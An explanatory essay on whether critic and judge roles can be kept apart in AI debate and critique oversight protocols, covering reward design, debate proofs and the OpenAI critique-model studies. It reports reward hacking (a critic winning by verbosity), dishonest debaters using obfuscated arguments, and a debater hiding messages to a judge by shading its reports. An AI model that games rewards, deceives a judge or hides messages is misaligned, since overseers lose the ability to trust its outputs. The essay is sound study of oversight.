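# Whether critic and judge roles can be separated in AI debate and oversight protocols

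## Proposer, critic and judge, and four ways to keep them apart

In debate and critique protocols, one AI model examines another model's answer, and a person or a third model judges that answer. AI safety researchers study these protocols as a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods for a weaker supervisor to oversee a stronger AI system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Some later protocols help a person check an answer, while others provide the training signal for the next model. Most treat criticizing an answer and judging it as separate jobs. If the jobs are mixed, the weaker supervisor may only repeat the critic's opinion, including its errors.

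A supervisor mainly needs a second model when it cannot solve the problem alone or lacks the time. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) noted that AI systems already performed some tasks at or above human level. They wanted AI to help with supervision, provided that the supervisor becomes more capable as the supervised model does and keeps its intended goals.

People use critics in the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and that checking a single fault someone has pointed out is easier still. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some support for the first claim. Models that solved 60 to 74% of code and logic problems on their own could tell right answers from wrong ones 76 to 91% of the time. This comparison makes checking look easier than it is, because random guessing would judge about half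 of the answers correctly but solve almost none of the problems.

### The three roles

One simple problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The proposer, the model whose answer is under examination, writes that 50 are divisible by 2 and 20 by 5, so the answer is 70 (the correct answer is 60). The critic objects that the last step counts the multiples of 10 twice. The judge sees that 10 belongs to both groups and rules the answer wrong, without having to solve the problem.

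Some papers call the proposer the generator, the prover or Alice, and the critic Bob. A verdict is a decision that an answer is right or wrong, or that one side has won, and a score is a number given to an answer. A critic may also declare a stance, which is a statement that it agrees or disagrees with the proposer.

To learn whether a critic helps, researchers need a baseline without one. They usually use consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer before the judge and no critic replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) assigns the consultant a side, which is wrong in half the cases. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it actually produced. Forcing a model to defend an answer it would not give weakens the baseline and makes debate look better than it should.

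### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took it from people instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which they preferred. A second network learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a value r, on the assumption that

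P(first clip preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

The chance is 50% when the values are equal and about 73% when one is higher by 1. The agent then trained on the predicted values and needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

Applied to language models, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. The model first learns to imitate answers written by people. A reward model then learns from human comparisons between answers, and the language model is trained to raise the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Even in RLHF, then, the reward comes from a model rather than directly from a human.

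Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) also uses a model to make the comparisons. Bai and colleagues showed a model two answers and a written principle and asked which answer satisfied the principle better. They trained a preference model on these choices, and it supplied the reward. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared RLAIF with reinforcement learning from human feedback on summaries and helpful dialogue, and human raters showed no significant preference for either. They also tried a method without a reward model, in which an off-the-shelf model rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, then rescaled to between −1 and 1.

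More recent set-ups keep the shortcut but ask the judge a different question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that mark each of a list of weighted criteria true or false; the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes asking a judge model the same question eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, its reward is 0.75.

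All these rewards are proxies, and a model in training can raise a proxy reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and so makes more messes to clean up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that this holds across all stochastic policies (all ways of behaving, including random ones) only if one of the two rewards is constant. A useful proxy therefore always leaves some room for hacking, although the theorem does not show how easily a model will find it in training.

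With a model as judge, the room lies in the judge's habits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias here includes preferences for things like long answers or flattery. Noise tends to cancel out over many answers, but bias shifts scores the same way each time, so a model can learn it. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. A critic should help by giving the judge reasons to mark down a long, confident, wrong answer. But a critic in training can also learn the judge's biases, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their critic began to win almost every round by writing at length.

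### Four senses of separation

"Separate critic and judge" can mean at least four things, and a protocol can have one without the others.

Separating the roles can mean using models with different weights for each role. Kenton and colleagues separate the judge this way but not the critic. Their judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is never updated during training, while a single stronger model plays both proposer and critic under different prompts, so training in either role changes the weights for both. In one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the judge was the same checkpoint that training started from. Human raters still preferred the trained model to the baseline 66% of the time. Shared weights evidently do not stop training from working, but they do give reason to expect correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models tend to make on the same items.

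A second way is to separate the outputs, so that the critic writes text and someone else produces the verdict or score. In the first stage of Bai and colleagues' method, a model criticises its own answer against a principle and then rewrites it. One model does both, but the criticism never becomes a score because training imitates the rewritten answers. Zhang and colleagues find that judges in rubric-based training usually write a critique and a verdict in one response. Elasky and colleagues' critic separates the two only partly. It argues in prose but must also declare whether it agrees with the proposer, which is effectively a verdict.

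Roles can also be separated by their payoffs, meaning who rewards whom and for what. In the debate training of Kenton and colleagues, if the proposer receives r, the critic receives 1 − r, so a proposer reward of 0.75 leaves the critic 0.25. The two roles share all their weights but have opposed incentives. Instructions can conflict with these payoffs. One prompt in that work tells the critic to act as an honest broker, naming one decisive error or else confirming that the answer is right. A critic that obeys and confirms a right answer receives little reward, because the judge will probably accept the answer and the reward will go to the proposer.

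A side experiment in the same work kept the proposer frozen and varied the critic's reward. One critic was rewarded for classifying answers correctly, as measured against ground truth, which trains it to be a second judge. Another was rewarded only when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, which trains it to be an advocate, in this case for the truth.

Finally, the roles may see different information. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the proposer and critic each reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. Elasky and colleagues have both sides speak simultaneously in each round, so neither can respond to what the other says in that round. In double consultancy, another comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge reads speeches for both answers in one transcript, but the two speakers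 never see each other's speeches. Comparing it with debate gives an estimate of how much refutation adds.

Some debate experiments also let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see. Elasky and colleagues point out that a gain in that setting may come from the debaters fetching evidence. Such a gain may not carry over to a judge who can see everything and still cannot tell whether the answer is right.

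### Why the jobs run together

None of these arrangements, including taking away the critic's score or its stance, frees the critic from making judgments. The solution that ended in 70 also did not show how it arrived at 50 and 20, or say whether 100 counts. A critic that passes over these faults and reports the double counting has already decided which fault matters. The honest-broker prompt explicitly requires this judgment, since a critic can't pick out the error that changes the outcome without first forming a view of the outcome. A critic that reports no fault has, for practical purposes, accepted the answer.

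The judge may do less judging than the protocol's designers assume. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that treat a critique as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony to summarise. In the example, a verifying judge looks at the number 10, while a summarising judge writes that the critic has found double counting and the answer is therefore wrong. Both judges give the same verdict here, but when the critic is mistaken their verdicts differ, because the summarising judge adopts the mistake.

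Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this when they varied the order in which a judge model writes its critique and its verdict, then trained other models on the resulting rewards. Putting the verdict first gave the best average result, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons with the weaker judge but in only four of eight with the stronger one. They suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict. I would not rely heavily on this result, because many of the margins are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The judge was also reading its own critique, which may influence it more or less than another model's would.

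One remedy is to make critiques checkable. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence that lets a separate verifier test the claim. The critique counts as valid only if the verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. In the double-counting example, the witness is the number 10. This separates the roles cleanly, because the verifier decides whether the critic's claim holds. It guards against false accusations but does much less about a critic that misses the fault or reports a true but harmless one.

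### Measuring whether a critic helps

Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Alone, it accepts 55 right answers and 30 wrong ones. With a critic's help, it accepts 53 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The last row of the table shows a judge that accepts everything.

| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
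| Judge alone | 55 | 30 | 65% | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Judge with critic | 53 | 15 | 78% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.38 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The judge alone correctly accepts 55 answers and correctly rejects 10, which gives it an accuracy of 65%. Accepting every answer would give 60%. The judge alone also accepts three quarters of the wrong answers.

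The Matthews correlation coefficient, MCC, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts that have no relation to the truth. Write TP for right answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and FN for right answers rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

For the judge alone that is (55 × 10 − 30 × 5) / √(85 × 60 × 40 × 15), or 400 divided by about 1,749, which gives 0.23. (For the judge that accepts everything the formula gives zero over zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

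Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for each class. A class's score is twice the number of correct verdicts in that class, divided by that doubled count plus the total number of errors. The judge alone scores 110/145, or 0.76, on right answers and 20/55, or 0.36, on wrong ones. Because both classes count equally, a judge cannot make up for ignoring one class by doing well on the larger one. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to push judges towards agreeing with the proposer, and accuracy can reward that habit.

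Training makes the problem with accuracy worse, because the proposer improves. If 90 of the 100 answers are right, and the lone judge accepts the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, its accuracy rises from 65% to 85% although it judges no better. MCC also depends on the mix of answers, but it falls to about 0.17, which wouldn't be mistaken for progress. Kenton and colleagues track MCC through training and treat a decline as a working sign of reward hacking. They chose it partly because it reflects errors in both directions, including when a critic persuades the judge to reject good answers.

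When verdicts become rewards, Elasky and colleagues regard wrongly accepted answers as a more serious error than wrongly rejected ones, since a wrong acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. If each acceptance earns a reward of 1, the judge alone gives 30 of its 85 rewards (35%) to wrong answers. With the critic, 15 of 68 rewards (22%) go to wrong answers, but two more right answers go unrewarded.

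A judge that always copied the critic's stance would get the same scores as the critic on all three measures, so high scores alone don't establish whether the judge checked anything. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed the judges' written responses to see whether the judge had worked through its own derivation for each verdict.

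## The original debate proposal and its proofs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true, useful information. A model trains by playing against copies of itself, and after training it can answer without a debate.

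"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument, not a full list of points for and against each place. A debater that abandons its line, say by switching to Hawaii, loses. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, the line they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out.

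In the original proposal, each debater is both proposer and critic, and only the judge decides the outcome. The debaters can share all their weights, because the rewards and the rule about who gives the verdict keep the roles separate. Neither debater has to defend an assigned side, so the game does not directly reward anyone for arguing for a falsehood.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. Much of the later theory is about a setting where the claim fails.

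### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

The mathematical argument replaces the human judge with a computer program that must run quickly, in what computer scientists call polynomial time. On its own, such a judge can answer only easy questions. If a model hands it a solution to check, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, like the factors of a large number. A second model adds more. The proposer now wins only if it has a statement x that survives every possible reply y from the critic, which in symbols is

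∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and H is the judge. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

They illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the critic identifies such a half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After 30 splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A proposer that lied about the total loses,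 and the judge only has to do some addition and one primality test.

The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. It also requires a good deal of judging from the critic, who must know at every split which half contains the error. The judge's task is small only because the critic has judged every earlier split correctly. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call the need to locate the error a serious obstacle for real models, which have limited computing power.

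### The image experiment

The 2018 paper tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels from the digit's strokes, four or six in all. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not misreport them. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, then kept it fixed during the debates. Training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct answers, which a real overseer lacks.

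| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a harder test for the honest debater because the liar tried all nine false digits for each image in separate games, and winning any one of them counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater still did much better there because it knew which lie it faced and could choose its pixels against that lie. Making the proposer commit to a claim before the critic speaks mattered about as much as having a critic.

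Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the rules allowed only pixels from the strokes, so an honest debater could not point to the gap where an 8 would have had ink. The debaters also had information that the judge lacked, and a search procedure with full access to the judge chose their moves. The experiment shows that honest selection of evidence can beat dishonest selection in a small game, but not whether a judge can follow a hard argument.

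### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates, mostly about physics questions, in which people served as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. The critic can ask a saved copy of the proposer what a statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. One trick, which the researchers called the obfuscated argument, still worked after all their changes.

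The simplest example again uses prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The dishonest proposer claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factor of x. The critic knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor x to identify which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The critic therefore has to guess a range. The proposer divides that range into ten more, and so on, until the debate almost certainly ends at a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks that range, finds the proposer's statement about it true, and rules for the dishonest proposer.

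A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, since factoring is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano give a more general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The proposer can defend each assertion in the same way, using a fresh statement. After two rounds of splitting, one of four assertions is false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 is false, so a critic picking at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

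An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument can say only that the conclusion is wrong and that each step has a small chance of being the reason. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound. If the judge trusts every argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge distrusts them all, honest experts lose whenever their case is long. A critic can therefore be right that a conclusion is wrong without being able to show where the argument fails, and the judge cannot safely rely on the critic's verdict alone.

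Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only when the argument is short enough for the debaters to search completely, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps fail. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Their evidence was a set of worked examples from human debates, with no measured success rate, but the logical construction does not depend on how often people succeeded.

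### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to stop splitting claims and make the proposer show all its work, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). A debate is doubly efficient if an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the solution is. In the paper's example of a model drafting a contract, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences whatever the contract's length.

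In the version for uncertain human judgments, the proposer states the probability that each step in the written-out reasoning comes out as "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on. A random draw with that probability settles the step, and both debaters contribute to the draw so that neither controls it. The critic can let the step pass or stop the debate to dispute the probability. If the critic disputes it, the judge samples human judgments on that one step and rules against the proposer if the stated probability was too far off. If the critic never objects, the final step gives the verdict.

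The protocol divides the work cleanly, since the critic chooses where to look and its objection has no effect until the judge has checked it. But the guarantee requires more human judgments than anyone would collect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with 192d² log 100 samples per check, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly errors in single steps affect the outcome. If that measure is 1, each check takes more than 19 million samples. This number does not grow with the length of the argument, as the theorem promises, but it is not a useful estimate of how many judgments to collect in practice.

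A larger difficulty is the length of the written argument. Brown-Cohen's later post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. For a large software change, the proposer would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Splitting claims was attractive because the proposer did not have to write all of this out.

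### A critic that gives probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), again splits claims into parts but changes the critic's task. The proposer, here called the prover, divides its claim into parts. The critic, here called the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true, including how the parts' truth may be linked, instead of looking for the false part. The prover then chooses which part to pursue and bets on whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that part until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

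This helps with the prime-number trick because the critic can now express its uncertainty. If one of ten ranges contains a factor, the critic can assign each assertion a 90% probability of being true. The proposer cannot locate the factor either, so it has no good way to pick the range where 90% is badly wrong. The rules also require the proposer to find an error in the critic's probabilities, whereas in the 2018 proof the critic had to find an error in the proposer's claims.

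The bet is meant to keep those numbers truthful. In the last round, if the critic has given a claim probability p, the prover receives

a × (outcome − p),

where the outcome is 1 if human judgment finds the claim true and 0 if it does not, and a is +1 for a bet that p is too low, −1 for a bet that it is too high and 0 for no bet. The critic receives the negative of that amount. Suppose the critic says 0.9 about claims of a kind that turn out true only 60% of the time. The prover bets that the number is too high. It gains 0.9 when the claim is false and loses 0.1 when it is true, an average gain of 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Had the critic said 0.6, neither bet would have made money on average.

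If the prover had to choose its bet before seeing the critic's number, the critic could profit by giving an extreme answer, such as 0 whenever it expected a bet on "too high". Because the prover bets second, any error it can detect costs the critic money. The critic therefore has an incentive to give numbers that the prover cannot reliably improve on, though these may still differ from the truth.

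Earlier rounds use the same formula, but with no human judgment available, the outcome is drawn at random from the critic's own probabilities for the parts. If the critic gave the whole claim 0.9 and then gives the parts probabilities that imply 0.6, the prover can gain from the inconsistency. Later rounds carry more weight, so a critic that lies consistently for a while loses more when its probabilities are finally scored against human judgment than it gained by lying.

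The critic has become a scorer, since it outputs only numbers, but it has not become the judge. It gains nothing from low scores if the prover can show that they are too low, and human judgment comes last and carries the most weight. Most rounds involve no human, though, and their payoffs depend on the critic's own scores. The protocol gives up the separation of outputs and relies on opposed payoffs to compensate.

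The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small errors in the parts must not have a large effect on the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the stability number ρ is 4 (lower is more stable). A claim that needs all of its n parts to be true has ρ = n, because a single error defeats it. Long mathematical proofs are of this kind, and the paper suggests having a computer check them instead. The protocol errs towards rejecting good answers, because an honest prover may lose if it can only offer an unstable argument, while instability doesn't help a dishonest prover. The definition of stability in the first version of the paper made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

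Even for stable arguments, an honest prover is guaranteed only a small average payoff, at least 1/ρ^(d+1) with d levels of splitting. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 that is 1/256, while the final bet alone can win or lose nearly 1. The critic must keep its detectable errors well below that guaranteed payoff. The proven bound on the critic's computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, and exponentially with the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, the exponential factor alone is about a billion. The proof constructs the truthful critic by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the correct answers. It shows that a good critic of limited size exists, but leaves open whether training would find one.

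### Sensitive debate

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that removes the probabilities again. The proposer splits its claim into parts and states an answer for each. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors among the parts would overturn the conclusion, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks one part at random, with chances that depend on how much each part matters to the conclusion, and the debate moves to that part. At the end, a human checks a single claim, and the proposer wins if its answer for that claim was right.

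Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false entries, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false entry about a quarter of the time. If the proposer instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, one false entry is enough to reverse the result. The critic would have to check all 50, and the protocol lets it reject the argument for that reason.

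If each claim is split into 99 parts, three levels of splitting produce 99³ final claims, about 970,000. A single run of the protocol catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. About 300 runs, each ending in one human judgment, are enough to catch it 99% of the time. For the same example, the published bound on prover-estimator debate is too large to be useful, because the 99 parts put a factor of 2²⁹⁷ into the critic's computation.

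Sensitive debate also has a stronger equilibrium guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For each dishonest prover there is a critic that beats it, but different provers may require different critics, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions. In sensitive debate, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they have not trained anything with sensitive debate.

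Of all these protocols, sensitive debate separates criticism from judgment most completely. The critic needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the proposer's answers, not whether any of them are true. But the protocol makes no use of the critic's knowledge of the subject. The critic solves an optimisation problem and draws a random number, which an ordinary program could do in simple cases like the majority vote. Li and colleagues ask whether some protocol could do better by using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer.

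They also prove that no protocol of this recursive kind can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ human judgments if it can only put questions to human judgment and has no information about how people reach their answers. This lower bound gives mathematical support to Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that debate can verify arguments only if they are small or robust.

A related paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), drops the critic and constructs proofs in which a single model convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works when the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, or when those judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is close to the stability that debate needs, so it is unclear how much the opponent was contributing in those cases.

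### An attempt to train the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate on language models using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the prover and the estimator as separate copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters. At the end of each debate, larger commercial models decided by majority vote, in place of human judgment.

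Neither role learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover's reward remained mostly negative or close to zero. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters behaved similarly. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the critic gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

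Guan and Hou matched these failures to the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes a critic with well-calibrated probabilities, but their critic's probabilities were not well calibrated. It assumes stable splits, but the prover's parts drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support. It assumes that each player responds well to the other, but the prover's behaviour hardly changed from where it started. It also assumes a reliable final judge, but the rewards had little to do with correctness.

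Guan and Hou attribute the result to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient training can learn, and say that lack of scale is not the whole explanation. Their experiment does not support so strong a claim. The prover barely changed, so it did not respond to its incentives, whether good or bad, and the models were very small by the standards of 2026. Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among the study's limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also replaced the critic's payoff. In the protocol, the prover's bets are meant to keep the critic's probabilities accurate, but Guan and Hou trained the critic directly on the final judge's labels, with a penalty equal to the squared error of each probability. The protocol's central mechanism therefore remains untested, which Guan and Hou partly acknowledge when they say that their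 results do not refute the framework. A later section describes simpler forms of debate that have trained more successfully with a model as judge.

### What the judge must be able to do

All these proofs reduce the judge's work to small questions and assume that the judge answers them correctly, or correctly often enough for repeated sampling to find the answer. The judge must also recognise whether the parts of an argument, if true, would establish the whole. Li and colleagues assume that people can check this easily. In the human debates, dishonest players exploited this step by making true statements with a misleading implication, and Barnes and Christiano had to add a rule that let the honest side dispute the implication.

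Judging the small questions can require great precision. In one honest physics argument from Barnes and Christiano, the two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about 4 percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could open with a popular falsehood and that no reply would change the judge's mind. They suggested training judges, taking a majority vote among several of them, and finding out which questions people judge badly. Voting helps if judges err independently, but not if most of them share the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their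 protocol leaves open.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Holland and colleagues object that a judge can reach the right verdict and still end up with beliefs that a debater chose to plant. Their example is doubly-efficient debate, in which the proposer must report a probability for every step but the judge tolerates small errors. Within that tolerance, the proposer can shade its reports slightly up or down to signal one thing or another about a matter unrelated to the question. Each report carries a tiny amount of information, which grows with the square of the shading, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposer still wins as often as it would without the shading, and the verdict is still correct.

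A debater using ordinary language has the same freedom in choosing which true points to raise, in what order and with what emphasis. A critic has little reason to object, since a zero-sum payoff on the verdict rewards it only for changing the verdict. Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to let the cross-examiner look for errors that lean in the same direction over several rounds. This gives the judge more work and catches persistent shading of the kind they studied, but the transcript can still contain hidden messages. Their result is about how much information a transcript can carry, and they did not measure whether a human judge would notice that information or be swayed by it. The later section on collusion covers the possibility that both debaters might use such a channel together.

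Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, more directly question the use of debate for training. Most of the earlier proofs show that a judge who watches ideal debaters can certify a correct answer, but not how the debaters come to know which answers are correct. Lechner and colleagues model debaters that don't initially know the judge's standard and have to infer it from a series of verdicts. A verdict against the proposer is hard to learn from, because the answer may have been wrong or the argument for it may have been bad, and the debaters never see the true answer.

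They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In the cooperative version, the critic still raises counterarguments, but does so to draw an informative verdict from the judge. The opposed payoffs that separate the critic from the proposer can therefore hinder learning. These worst-case constructions do not show how often language models would meet such cases, but they make it unsafe to assume that debaters will learn honesty from a game because it has an honest equilibrium.

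Lechner and colleagues prove that a judge's mistakes can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. There, the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes, and over time the learner's error rate settles near the rate of wrong labels. In debate, on problems where a learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. Even if the judge errs only occasionally, the proposer could be wrong much more often than the judge, however long training runs.

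## OpenAI's critique models: critics that advise human evaluators

In debate, a judge's occasional mistakes can do disproportionate damage, so it matters whether a critic makes human judges more accurate. Two OpenAI studies looked at a simpler arrangement than debate, in which a critic describes an answer's faults and a person judges the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) applied this to summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied it to computer code. The studies used older models, GPT-3-style and from the GPT-4 family, so their percentages are a poor guide to what a critic can find today, but the problems they ran into persist.

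### Critiques of summaries

Contractors wrote questions that each asked for a summary of one aspect of a short story, Wikipedia article or news article. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned a single model to imitate people at several tasks, including writing a summary, saying whether a summary has a flaw, writing a critique, and saying whether a critique is valid and helpful. The proposer and the critic therefore shared all their weights. Saunders and colleagues expected the model to be able to detect, as critic, any mistake it could detect as proposer.

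In the main experiment, contractors listed as many faults in a summary as they could find, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to read. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more faults. In model-written summaries, they found at least one fault 78% of the time with the critiques and 54% without them, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The largest increase was in minor faults.

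These numbers would also change in this way if contractors accepted false critiques. As a check, Saunders and colleagues had some contractors write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Readers with the model's help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the faults listed by assisted readers to be valid, and 73% of those listed by unassisted readers. So the critiques did not make readers noticeably more likely to accept false criticisms of bad summaries. The check did not cover good summaries, where a convincing false critique would do the most harm.

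The critic wrote text and the contractor made the decision, but the contractor still saw some of the model's judgment. The model had to critique even a perfect summary, so the existence of a critique did not show that the model thought the summary was flawed. However, the critiques were sorted by the model's own estimates of how helpful they were, and contractors could see those estimates. Contractors edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

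That estimate was not a verdict on the summary, but later work gives a reason to be careful about showing a model's judgments to a human judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant. The analysis covered items on which the AI was not confident. When the assistant's overall judgment was wrong, people who saw it with its evidence and reasoning did worse than they did without help.

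Listing faults is a different task from deciding which answer is better. Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped people choose the better answer, treating the majority view of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people made individual contractors significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only a small gain that could have been noise.

### Detecting a fault and stating it

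A critic can only help a judge with the faults it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing (C). They put all three on one scale by measuring the quality of the answer that each ability leads to:

- For G, take one answer from the model.
- For D, take two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
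- For C, take two answers and have the model write one critique of each. A person says whether each critique is valid and how severe the fault is, and the answer with the less severe fault is the one to keep.

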